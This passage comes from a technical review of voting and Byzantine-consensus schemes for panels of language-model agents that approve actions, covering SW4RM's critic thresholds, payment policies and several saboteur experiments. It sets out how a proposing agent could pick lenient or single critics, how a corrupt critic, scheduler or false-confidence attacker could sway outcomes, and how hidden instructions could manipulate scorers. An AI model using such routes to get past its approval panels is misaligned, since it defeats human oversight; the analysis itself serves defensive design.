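- The critics' average confidence is at least 0.7.
- At least 80% of the critics pass the item.
- The standard deviation of the scores is at most 2.0.

The coordinator must hand the decision to a human if the standard deviation is above 3.0, if any critic's confidence is below 0.3, if a critic asks for a human, or if time runs out before enough votes arrive. The specification does not define how many votes are enough. If an item meets neither set of conditions, the coordinator presumably sends it back for revision. The same defaults apply to both a requirements document and a live deployment, whereas some other designs require more approvals for riskier actions or give certain members a veto.

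### How one critic can change the result

Suppose four critics each give an item a score of 6.5 with confidence 0.65, and three of them pass it. A fifth critic then gives it a score of 10 with confidence 1 and passes it too.

Four critics each score a second item 8, with confidence 0.8, and pass it. A fifth scores it 0, with confidence 1, and fails it.

| | Needed for approval | Close item, four critics | Close item, all five | Good item, four critics | Good item, all five |
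|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | at least 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.47 | 8.0 | 6.10 |
| Average confidence | at least 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Share that pass it | at least 80% | 75% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Standard deviation | at most 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Result | | not approved | approved | approved | a human decides |

The close item fails three of the four conditions until the fifth critic votes, then meets all four. The fifth critic gave full marks, but a score of 8.3 would have been enough. Weighting by confidence raises this critic's share of the total weight from 20% to 28%, but that is not the main problem, because an unweighted mean would also have passed, at 7.2. The extra vote also relaxes the pass requirement, because 80% of four critics means all four, while 80% of five allows one to fail the item.

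If only the fifth critic can assess the item properly, approval may be the right result. But each critic sets its own confidence, and the specification has no step that compares that confidence with the critic's past accuracy. The log-odds weights from voting theory depend on measured accuracy, so a critic could not raise its weight just by reporting higher confidence.

The agent that submits an item also lists the critics it wants. If four critics reject its plan, it could resubmit the plan and add a fifth critic that tends to be generous. It could also ask for only one critic. If that critic passes the plan with a score of 7 and a confidence of 0.7, the plan meets all four conditions, because a single score has a standard deviation of zero. The operator should therefore set a minimum number of critics and choose them independently of the proposing agent.

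The good item would have gone through without the fifth critic, but that critic's score of 0 raises the standard deviation to 3.2, so the coordinator has to involve a human. The operator may want this. If the item is a plan to delete a folder and only the fifth critic notices that the folder holds the last backups, its objection prevents their loss. But a compromised critic could hold up every good proposal in the same way.

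A less conspicuous critic could give the item a 1. The standard deviation would then be 2.8, too high for approval but too low to force escalation. The item would presumably go back for revision, and the critic could do the same next time without alerting anyone.

A larger panel weakens the effect of a single score. If five critics give a score of 8 and a sixth gives 0, the standard deviation is 2.98, just below the limit for escalation. This calculation divides by the number of scores, as the specification's example does. Another common formula divides by one less and gives 3.27, which would force escalation. The specification doesn't state which formula to use. Whatever the panel's size, a critic that wants escalation can also ask for a human or state a confidence below 0.3.

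The human also has to be available. If nobody answers by the deadline, the scheduler applies a fallback that the operator chose in advance, which either denies the request or settles it automatically. Denial gives one hostile critic a veto whenever no human answers in time, while automatic settlement could let a proposal through despite disagreement serious enough to need a human.

Using the median score would reduce the influence of a single critic. With or without the fifth critic, the median is 6.5 for the close item and 8 for the good one, so a median rule would have rejected the close item and approved the good one. But it would also have ignored a lone critic that noticed the last backups, so the operator would still want a separate way for one member to call a human.

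### What written policy cannot catch

The proposal to delete the backups could pass all of these controls if the critics misread the word "active" and gave the proposal high scores with high confidence. Their close agreement would also help it pass, because the fourth condition rewards agreement whether or not the critics are right.

Payments have the same weakness. Under Wang's sample policy, a compromised agent that has already made its first payment could wait until 09:00 and send five payments of 100 to recipients on the list. This would use up the day's budget within seconds without breaking any rule. The daily limit caps the loss at 500 but does not prevent it. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent could also agree on an inflated price below the limit, and Wang's policy would allow this because it checks each agent separately. This suggests that written limits are more useful for capping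 losses than for detecting bad decisions.

Rules about the form of messages do not cover persuasion either. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that an agent can put a manipulative argument in a message that passes every check. The other agents still read the argument, and it may change their votes.

People also write rules that permit more than they intended. An agent under Wang's protocol can have several policies at once, and a payment goes through if any one of them allows it, so adding a policy can only extend what the agent may do. Suppose the normal policy permits payments of up to 100 to known suppliers. During an outage, someone adds an emergency policy that permits payments of up to 1,000 and leaves the list of recipients empty. An empty list allows any recipient, so the agent can now pay 900 to a stranger despite the normal policy. The protocol requires a fingerprint or face scan when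 someone clears a list or raises a limit, but this helps only if that person understands what the change permits.

Requiring a payment to satisfy every policy would avoid this problem, but one badly written rule could then block every payment. Wang's approach is convenient when each policy covers a different supplier, but the owner has to review all the policies together.

A rule can also be hard for software to apply. In SW4RM, a critic requests human review in its written recommendations, so the coordinator has to recognise the request in ordinary prose. If it misses an unusually worded request, it may approve an item that should have gone to a human. A separate yes-or-no field for the request would be safer.

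The most serious weakness is that an attacker might take over SW4RM's scheduler, which sets the policy limits, carries the messages, usually counts the votes and contacts the humans. Whoever controls it could lower the required score to zero, leave out unwelcome votes or never call for a human, even if all the critics were honest. An operator's calculation of how many Byzantine members a panel can tolerate does not include the scheduler.

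Each decision in SW4RM records which version of the policy applied. This helps an auditor find a policy change afterwards, provided the auditor has a copy of the records that the scheduler cannot alter. It does not stop a bad decision from taking effect.

Wang instead gives the owner's phone authority over policy. The signing software accepts a policy only if its digital fingerprint appears in a certificate signed from that phone, so an attacker who takes over the agent can request a looser policy but cannot install one. Wang accepts that none of the protocol's guarantees hold if the attacker controls the phone. This is probably still an improvement for most companies, because the phone, unlike an agent, does not constantly process untrusted proposals.

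A panel could depend less on the scheduler if each critic signed its vote together with the fingerprint of the policy it applied. The program that carries out approved actions would then check the signatures, the policy and the vote count itself. It would have to get the policy's fingerprint and the list of valid critics from a source the scheduler cannot change, because a scheduler that could add its own critics could still produce enough valid votes for approval.

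## Experiments on whether language-model agents reach agreement

A policy can set the number of rounds and the weight needed for approval, but the agents still have to reach a result that meets those terms. Researchers have mostly tested whether agents can do this using tasks much simpler than judging a proposal to delete backups.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz and colleagues designed a game in which each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has 50 rounds to agree on one number. In each round, every agent sends the others a number and a short explanation, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when 66% of all agents vote to stop. The result is valid if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. A group that runs out of rounds fails, even if its numbers match.

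No agent gains more from one number than from another. Without saboteurs, a few lines of code could win the game by having each agent state its starting number and then adopt the lowest one stated. The language models had no such rule and had to coordinate by reading one another's messages.

The researchers used two open models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. They warned some groups that saboteurs might be present. The table covers games in which every agent was honest.

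| Groups | Valid agreement | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% | 11–22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% | 60–74% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned about saboteurs | 59.1% | 48–70% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% | 65–84% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% | 37–56% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% | 25–43% |

Berdoz and colleagues show their intervals only in charts, so the ranges here come from applying the same formula (the Wilson interval) to 25 runs per setting. The number of runs per setting is uncertain, because the paper reports 600 runs in total but 25 runs in each of 12 settings would make 300. If the total is 300, chance could just about explain the difference between groups of 4 and groups of 16, but the difference between the two models is far too large to be chance.

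The unwarned groups also finished in about half the time. Berdoz and colleagues say they left any mention of saboteurs out of these groups' instructions, but according to the printed instructions, they also told the agents that every agent was honest and that they should trust one another. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and some of the difference may come from the reassurance.

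### Groups that never stop

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, all using Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents were told to keep the honest agents from agreeing while appearing cooperative. Adding just one sharply cut the success rate. The groups mainly lost what quorum theory calls liveness, since most failed games ran out of time and few ended with an invalid result.

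The stopping rule helps explain this. With one Byzantine agent, the group has nine members and needs six votes to stop, so it can stop even if two of the eight honest agents don't vote to. With three or four Byzantine agents, it needs eight votes, so every honest agent must vote to stop if the Byzantine agents never do.

The instructions may also have contributed. One line given to the warned agents requires all agents to propose the same value to win, but other lines require only the honest agents to match. A single saboteur can prevent all agents from matching forever, so an agent that followed the first line literally would keep waiting.

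Invalid results were rare partly because the game makes them easy to avoid. To produce one, most of the honest agents would have to vote to stop while seeing that their numbers did not match. A committee whose members all misread the word "active" in the same way would see no disagreement to warn them. The finding is good evidence that small models can stall, but it provides very little evidence about how often a group would approve something harmful.

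The attack was also mild, because all the Byzantine agents used the same strategy and each had to send every agent the same message. Agents with something to gain might behave differently, for example by insisting on their own number.

### The same problem with other models

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* tested a similar game with 15 honest agents using Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Agents saw only the previous round's numbers, without explanations, and the group succeeded if all honest agents held the same number after the last round. Agents did not vote on whether to stop, so reluctance to stop cannot explain the failures.

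Without saboteurs, the groups agreed in 60% to 90% of games, depending on the settings. With two saboteurs, the rate ranged from 0% to 80%, though there were only ten games per setting. With six, the groups never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. In classical theory, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven saboteurs with the right algorithm.

The researchers then added a filter that, like W-MSR, discards extreme values before each agent chooses its next number. When it removed as many values from each end as there were saboteurs, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Agreement also rose, from 60% to 100%, when there were no saboteurs but the filter was set for six. With 15 agents, removing six values from each end leaves only a few in the middle, so the agents have little left to disagree about.

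The saboteurs were easy to filter out because they didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the range, where it removes values automatically. According to the paper, a saboteur proposing ordinary-looking numbers could get past it. Still, an operator who needs agents to settle on a number should probably rely mostly on software to narrow the range.

Stronger models do much better at simple agreement tasks. *AgentsNet* (2025) scored ten models on several coordination problems, with 1.00 as the best possible score. On its agreement task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.00 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.99, compared with 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.67 for Llama 4 Scout. Choosing a single leader was harder for most models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored only 0.19.

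These scores suggest that the failures in the number games come largely from using small models. They don't show how stronger models would cope with saboteurs, and even the best models in *AgentsNet* are from 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat of either number game with a frontier model from 2026. The next section covers some other experiments in which language-model agents were fairly resistant to saboteurs.

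### Waiting for every offer

A group can avoid stalling by deciding before everyone has answered. In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) compared three policies for an agent that requests offers from 5, 9 or 12 others. Under the low policy, the agent closes at the first response or when time runs out. Under the medium policy, it accepts the first valid offer, and under the high policy, it waits for all offers. The table shows the average delay in milliseconds for two-minute runs.

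| Agents making offers | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 4–5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 5–7 | 4–6 | 5.3 |

The paper's measurements do not support its abstract's claim that stricter policies make negotiation more robust and fairer but increase delay and the number of messages. In two-hour runs with 12 agents, each round took 6.0 milliseconds under the high policy and 8.35 under the medium policy. The high policy also produced fewer offers, 1,548 against 1,740, but only because it completed fewer rounds. Both policies collected exactly 12 offers per round.

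The experiments also give little evidence that the high policy improves robustness. Lorenzoni and colleagues tested no attacks and did not measure fairness. In the short runs, every offer arrived even under the low policy, so waiting for all of them brought no visible benefit. The short runs under the high policy also recorded no acceptances, so they don't show any agent choosing an offer.

The agents were scripted Python programs, not language models, which explains why they answered within milliseconds. With language models, the wait could be much longer. If each agent independently has a 95% chance of answering within ten seconds, the chance that all 12 do so is only 54%. *LLM-X* usefully shows that its message-handling software can run for 12 hours without slowing down, but it provides almost no evidence about how language-model agents negotiate.

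### When two answers say the same thing

Software can check whether two numbers match, but if agents answer in their own words, the protocol needs another way to decide whether they agree. For example, one validator might write that a folder is "safe to remove" and another that "no live system depends on it". Those could be the same judgement, or the second could leave open whether the folder holds the last backups.

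In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) studied whether ten agents, two of them Byzantine, reached agreement on 50 claims about the climate. For each claim, every agent used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether the evidence supported it, refuted it or was insufficient, and wrote a short rationale.

The protocol first groups the agents by verdict. It then uses a language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Answers with similar meanings should point in similar directions. If at least five agents with the leading verdict gave answers within about 37 degrees of a central answer, the protocol certifies both the verdict and a summary of the reasoning. If the answers are too far apart, it can certify the verdict alone, as long as that verdict leads by at least one vote.

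Xu, Ounis and colleagues then created attackers that gave the same verdict as most honest agents and cited real evidence, but distorted the reasoning. Some changed the scope of a conclusion, for instance by widening the period it covered. Others replaced the argument with one the evidence did not support. In a pilot with ten claims, 70% to 100% of the distorted answers got into the certified group, depending on the type of attack.

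Part of the problem was that the software did not apply the test as written. It linked any two answers that were close enough and accepted the whole chain, so if A was close to B and B was close to C, all three counted as agreeing, even when A and C were far apart. Only 30% of the simplest replaced arguments passed the written test, but 70% entered the group through this chaining.

The researchers also compared five ways of spotting distorted answers. The table shows how many distorted answers each method caught when set to wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. The ranges cover attackers that imitated the honest agents' style and attackers that did not.

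| Test | Changed scope | Replaced reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between embeddings | 0–2% | 6–8% |
| Words shared with the other answers | 38–40% | 68–80% |
| Evidence cited by the other answers | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 10–30% | 40–50% |
| A model trained to detect contradictions | 25% | 5% |

The last two rows are based on only ten claims, so their exact figures mean little. The word test, the simplest of the five, lists the words that appear in more than half of the other answers and measures how much an answer overlaps with that list. It probably works better than embeddings because embeddings are designed to ignore small differences in wording, and a distorted answer may differ only in a word such as "all" or "some".

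An attacker who knows about the word test can defeat it. "The folder holds the only copies, not spare ones" and "the folder holds spare copies, not the only ones" have opposite meanings but contain the same words. Xu, Ounis and colleagues did not test such an attack.

No angle limit would have worked well in the embedding test, because honest agents explained the same verdict so differently that a limit loose enough to keep 90% of them would also have let in most of the attackers. The format of the answers mattered more than the limit. In a small experiment with eight claims, replacing free text with answers of at most six words reduced the typical distance between honest answers from 0.430 to 0.020 radians, while the attackers stayed at about 0.7. The honest answers were then nearly identical, so ordinary text comparison would have been enough. A committee that approves actions should therefore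 use fixed fields wherever possible, such as "other restore points: yes or no".

Xu, Ounis and colleagues also prove that testing the agents' reasoning cannot safely decide more cases than counting their verdicts. To guarantee that the verdict is the honest agents' choice, their test needs a group of at least seven of the ten agents. At most three agents can then hold any other verdict, so the lead is at least four votes, and Byzantine agents control only two. A rule that requires a lead of more than two votes would therefore also approve all of these cases. On the 50 claims, the two rules approved the same ones.

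One claim exposed a simpler flaw in how the protocol broke ties. Five honest agents found the evidence insufficient, and three thought it supported the claim. The two Byzantine agents sided with the three, which produced a tie. The protocol broke it using a fixed order that put "support" first, then certified the honest minority's verdict with five valid signatures. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed the problem. The protocol had previously required this only when it certified a verdict alone.

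### Does discussion improve a vote?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether agents need to discuss their answers before voting on them. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The study compared a majority vote on their first answers with a vote taken after the agents had read one another's answers and revised their own.

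| Average accuracy | One agent | Vote on first answers | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting without discussion did best for both models, but much of the difference comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of discussion. Without arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.2% by voting and 73.4% with discussion. Llama 3.1 8B still did better by voting, with 69.7% against 67.2%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored about the same either way on two of the benchmarks.

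Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent keeps a tally for each possible answer and adds one whenever another agent gives that answer. Suppose an agent's tally is 6 for the correct answer and 4 for the wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 60%. Five other agents, each also 60% likely to be correct, will on average add 3 to the correct answer's tally and 2 to the wrong one's. The agent's new belief is 9/15, still 60%. Any one discussion can raise or lower the agent's belief in the correct answer, but on average the belief does not change.

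The model assumes that agents only count answers and do not evaluate arguments, which leaves out the main reason for holding a discussion. It does not cover an agent that finds its own mistake by reading another's working, as in the example from Ruan and colleagues. In the experiments, though, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, which suggests that copies of one small language model rarely correct each other more often than they mislead each other.

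The result also depends on the agents being equally good. A weak agent among strong ones should improve, because the answers it adds to its tally are better than its own. This fits the large improvement Ruan and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1-8B when it exchanged reasoning with stronger models.

Discussion would be valuable if agents changed only their wrong answers. When the researchers used the answer key to enforce this, accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose to about 83%. No answer key is available in practice, so they also had agents keep any answer that matched the majority. This raised accuracy after two rounds to 76.3%, still slightly below the vote without discussion.

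A group that discusses a question can end with a vote or continue until enough members agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using three agents with different expert roles. With Llama 3 8B, voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher than requiring agreement on reasoning tasks, but 2.8 points lower on knowledge tasks.

The advantage of voting on reasoning tasks varied widely. It was 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 points on reading comprehension, but only 0.2 points on questions that take several steps to answer. Groups that voted also had to discuss for three rounds first, while groups that needed agreement finished after 1.42 rounds on average. Some of the advantage may come from the extra discussion, although in a separate test on the multi-step questions, more rounds before the vote slightly reduced accuracy.

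Two results matter for approval committees. When agents could vote for as many answers as they liked, 59% of discussions ended without a decision because the agents tended to approve everything. Groups that required agreement were also better at recognising when a text did not contain the answer to a reading question. An approval committee similarly needs to recognise when the evidence does not settle whether a folder is safe to delete.

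Whether voting or requiring agreement works better may change as models improve. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that voting worked better for models with about 8 billion parameters, while requiring agreement generally worked better for models with 30 billion or more. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or most common line of argument even when it was wrong. No published comparison appears to use frontier models from 2026, so the results for small models may not apply to them.

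Groups working on real questions also fail differently from those in the number games. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 2,677 records of agent conversations in which the group reached its decision badly. The agents agreed too early without checking the answer in 1,913 records and kept switching or splitting between answers in 834, with some records showing both problems. A number game with nothing at stake cannot reveal premature agreement, because any honest agent's starting number is acceptable.

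One easy precaution is to have every agent write its own answer before it sees anyone else's. Kaesberg and colleagues found that this improved results by up to 3.3%. It also leaves a record of each agent's initial answer, so an operator can check whether the discussion changed the result.

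## Experiments on weighting schemes with corrupted members

Most of the groups in the last section counted every agent equally. In voting theory, members that are right more often should get more weight, but then an attacker can target the weights as well as the votes. Researchers have built several systems that weight or score language-model agents and have tested them with supposedly corrupt members. The results are hard to compare because these members range from an evaluator that colludes with a saboteur to a weaker model that makes unintentional errors.

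### Weights from quality and trust

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, describe a protocol called WBFT for groups of different language models. Each member's weight is

W = αA + βB

where A is the member's share of the group's total quality score and B is its share of the total trust score. The settings α and β add up to 1 and determine how much each part counts.

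The model that receives a user's question leads the round. It sends its answer to the other members. Each of them writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless it rates its own higher. If the votes in favour, including the leader's own, carry more than two-thirds of the total weight, the leader sends the members a signed proof. The members check and confirm the proof, and the group adopts the answer if the confirmations also carry more than two-thirds of the weight. The leader can then adjust the weights for the next round based on how the members answered and voted.

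For the quality scores, 15 volunteers rated ten models on tasks such as everyday advice, reasoning and writing code. Qwen 2.5 averaged 88.7 out of 100 and SparkDesk 77.6. Converting the scores to quality weights widened this gap, giving Qwen 2.5 a weight of 0.206 and SparkDesk 0.027, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

Such uneven weights undermine the safety proof. Luo and colleagues prove that WBFT works if at most a third of the members are Byzantine, but the proof treats all members as having equal weight. By that count, a group of ten can tolerate three Byzantine members. If quality and trust count equally and all members have the same trust score, the top three models have 41% of the weight, more than the one-third limit from quorum theory.

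Luo and colleagues drew the trust scores from a bell curve, not from observing any model, and they do not describe running a corrupted model. They define security as the probability that the leader's answer wins the required two-thirds, and they report that it rises as trust becomes more uneven. This is a poor measure of safety. Suppose five members each approve the leader's answer half the time. With equal weights, four must approve, which happens 19% of the time. If one member has all the weight, its approval is enough, and "security" rises to 50%. The measure also counts approval of a corrupt leader's answer as a success.

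A corrupt leader might not need to persuade anyone, because each leader sets the weights it uses to count the votes. The published steps have members check the leader's proof but don't specify how they would check the leader's weights.

The volunteers also preferred WBFT's answers to those of a single model or a group without the protocol. But these were the same 15 people whose ratings had set the quality weights, and they judged answers to the same questions.

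### Scores from evaluators

A WBFT group votes on one answer at a time, so it can adopt a mediocre answer from the leader when another member has a better one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system without a leader. Worker agents all answer the question at the same time, and evaluator agents score every answer. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

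Each evaluator scores an answer out of 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains faulty logic. The system treats each evaluator's five scores as a point in five-dimensional space and combines these points into their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If each evaluator gave only one score per answer, this would be the ordinary median, the middle score.

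To see why a median helps, suppose three evaluators each score a good answer and a bad one out of 100, and the third is corrupt.

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 (corrupt) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 80 | 84 | 0 | 54.7 | 80 |
| Bad answer | 30 | 35 | 100 | 55.0 | 35 |

The bad answer has a slightly higher mean, while the good one has a much higher median. Each one-point change in the corrupt evaluator's score moves the mean by a third of a point. The median stays within the range of the two honest scores, whatever score the third evaluator gives. If evaluator 2 were also corrupt and gave the same scores as evaluator 3, the medians would be 0 and 100.

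In Jo's tests, the workers were small open models, and the evaluators were stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Corrupt workers inserted advertisements into their answers and changed numbers at random. Corrupt evaluators gave full marks to the corrupt workers and zero to the other workers.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs scored 71%. Jo gives 64% for a system that needs two-thirds of the votes and 50% for one that needs a majority. Jo did not run either of these systems, and instead assumed that the leader always has the worst answer that could still pass. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer for a two-thirds vote and the fifth-best for a majority. A typical leader would do better. Jo also doesn't report how a simple vote among the workers would have done, which is the obvious comparison on a multiple-choice test.

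DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of how many members were corrupt. The simulated rival systems took longer with each corrupt member, because Jo assumed that every corrupt member would lead a round before any honest one did. If such a system picks leaders in random order, a group with two corrupt members out of nine loses only a quarter of a round on average. DecentLLMs' constant decision time is still useful if an attacker can predict who will lead.

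Jo also used one question to test how many corrupt evaluators the system could withstand. With eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer until there were seven corrupt ones. It then chose the answer with the advertisement, although honest evaluators were still a majority. The geometric median probably failed because the seven false scores were identical, while the eight honest scores differed and partly offset each other. Jo notes that disagreement among honest evaluators makes this method more vulnerable. On the scores Jo prints, an ordinary median of each answer's total would have favoured the best honest answers by 66 to 39.

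### Weights from confidence

Quality scores and trust records describe a member's general ability. Its confidence in a particular answer might be more useful, because even a good model sometimes guesses. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CP-WBFT, a protocol that weights votes by this confidence and has two versions.

In the first version, the agent states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. The second version estimates confidence from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it writes. The researchers average these over the answer and feed them to a probe, a small program they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. On test questions, the probes classified about 85% of answers correctly for school mathematics and 93% to 95% for a safety test.

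In each round, every agent compares its confidence with that of the agents it can hear from, and adopts the answer of a more confident one. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

Suppose four members of the database panel say that the backups must stay, with confidence between 0.85 and 0.95. The cost member, which has one vote in ten under the panel's original weights, wants to delete them and states a confidence of 1. Under this rule, all four switch to the cost member's answer, and the panel approves the deletion unanimously.

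Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, one using a stronger model and six using a weaker one. They call the six weaker agents Byzantine, but these agents answered as well as they could and reported their confidence honestly. The table covers groups in which all agents could message one another. The safety test, XSTest, measures whether a model recognises harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

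| Task and source of confidence | Members right before | Members right after | Group's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated | 70.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Mathematics, from inside the model | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety test, stated | 25.7% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Safety test, from inside the model | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

The two versions used different models and questions, so the table is not a fair comparison of them. In the first row, 70% of the seven agents' answers were correct before any exchange. Even if the one strong agent was always right, the six supposedly Byzantine agents must have been right at least 65% of the time on average.

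Stated confidence may even have lowered the group's accuracy on the safety test. The group's answer was right 30% of the time, compared with 80% in an earlier run with the same models and questions but no confidence scores. Each figure comes from only ten questions, and the agents also exchanged answers differently in the two runs.

### What the 85.71% improvement measures

Zheng and colleagues most emphasise an improvement of 85.71%, which comes from the version that reads confidence inside the model. This is the percentage-point rise in the share of members with the right answer, from one of seven (14.29%) before the exchange to all seven afterwards.

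The researchers got this result in two of the seven arrangements they tested. In one, all agents could message one another. In the other, the strong agent was at the centre, linked directly to each of the others. In the other five arrangements, only two to four members ended with the right answer, although the group's answer was still right every time.

The set-up largely determines the size of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions for each task that the strong model could answer and the weak one could not, so the starting figure was one in seven for every task. When they used 15 agents, 14 of them weak, the improvement rose to 93.33 points only because more members started out wrong. Even if the ten questions had been a random sample, ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level.

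The protocol worked with six of seven members supposedly Byzantine, although the classical limit is fewer than a third. The result is consistent with that limit, which is for guaranteeing agreement whatever the bad members do. The six weak agents were mistaken members, in the terms used earlier: they followed the protocol, told everyone the same thing and revealed when they were unsure. The group also did not have to rely on counting votes, because the probe provided separate evidence about which answer was right, and that evidence was good enough for a single correct member to suffice.

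Systems can also tolerate more real saboteurs than the limit allows if the saboteurs attack badly. The filter in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, which removes extreme numbers, kept working when more than a third of the agents were saboteurs. According to the paper, some attack could succeed beyond the limit, but not every attack will.

### False confidence

The obvious way to attack CP-WBFT is to lie about confidence. Lee and colleagues tested this on groups of seven with at least one attacker. The attacker sent an old answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1. In a group working on AIME 2025 mathematics problems, 62% of members were right before the exchange and none were right afterwards.

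Their objection clearly applies to the version with stated confidence. Whether it applies to the version that looks inside the model depends on who runs the probe. If the operator runs every model and reads the activations directly, a member cannot report a false number. If members run on their owners' computers, an owner can send any number and the others cannot check it. An operator also cannot probe a model such as GPT-5 that is available only through its provider, which does not reveal the activations.

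Lee and colleagues describe CP-WBFT as relying on self-reported confidence and do not separate the two versions, so their results provide little evidence about a probe run by a trusted operator. Such a probe could also be vulnerable, because Zheng and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary right and wrong answers, and an attacker might find misleading text that makes a model both wrong and confident.

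### Letting each receiver judge

Lee and colleagues propose a protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent ignores what other agents say about their own reliability and judges every answer it receives. The work is listed at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Each agent starts by answering the question and scoring its own answer from 0 to 1. It then receives its neighbours' answers and scores them too, using a prompt that tells it to solve the problem independently first. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers among those that score below its own, where F is the maximum number of unreliable neighbours it expects. It then reads the remaining answers with their scores and decides whether to revise its own. The experiments repeated this for six rounds.

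The approach resembles W-MSR, the rule from quorum theory that discards extreme numbers, but agents discard answers only from the bottom. This means the network only has to be (F + 1)-robust, which takes fewer links. Seven agents that can all message one another meet this condition for F = 3.

Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gave to any reliable agent's answer. The scores are the agent's own opinions, so the proof does not show that the kept answers are correct.

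The table shows results for groups of seven in which all agents could message one another. Each group had four strong agents, two weak agents and one attacker, except on HMMT-25, another mathematics competition, where each had four strong agents and three attackers. The last column shows how often the strong agents in the Self-Anchored Consensus runs were correct before exchanging messages.

| Task | Strong model | CP-WBFT, majority right | Self-Anchored Consensus, majority right | Strong agents at the start |
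|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 43.0% | 80.0% | 81% |
| Common sense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 74.4% | 68% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 93.3% | 100% |

Self-Anchored Consensus resisted this attack far better than CP-WBFT, but in most rows it did about as well as one strong agent working alone. It did better than that on MATH-500 and worse on HMMT-25. The four strong agents solved every problem at first, so a simple majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. The exchange gave the attackers a chance to change correct answers.

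With seven agents and six rounds, the protocol also calls a language model 91 times, compared with 7 for a simple vote. Lee and colleagues do not compare the two, which is the main gap in their evidence.

Lee and colleagues tested only one attack, on groups of seven and nine agents, and it was easy to recognise. An agent that solves a problem can usually tell that the answer to a different problem is wrong. A plausible mistake, such as treating `/backups/active/` as a folder of spare copies, would be much harder to score correctly. They acknowledge that an overconfident weak agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

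Agents must read each other's messages to judge them, which exposes them to manipulation. In the mathematics tests, the agents mostly exchanged short final answers, which leave little room for this. If agents exchange full arguments, an attacker could hide instructions in the text telling the receiver to score it highly.

### Do language-model agents resist saboteurs?

Before designing CP-WBFT, Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment without confidence scores and concluded that groups of language-model agents are more reliable than groups of traditional agents. Berdoz and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single saboteur could often prevent agreement, though the two experiments differ in almost every important respect.

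| | Zheng and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues | *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | answer questions correctly | agree on any starting number | agree on any number |
| Corrupt members | weaker models doing their best | agents told to prevent agreement | agents told to pull the others apart |
| Success | the group's answer is right | all honest agents match and the group votes to stop | all honest agents match after the last round |
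| Result | 70–90% right in mathematics with 6 of 7 corrupt | far fewer agreements with 1 of 9 corrupt | 0–80% agreement with 2 of 17 corrupt |

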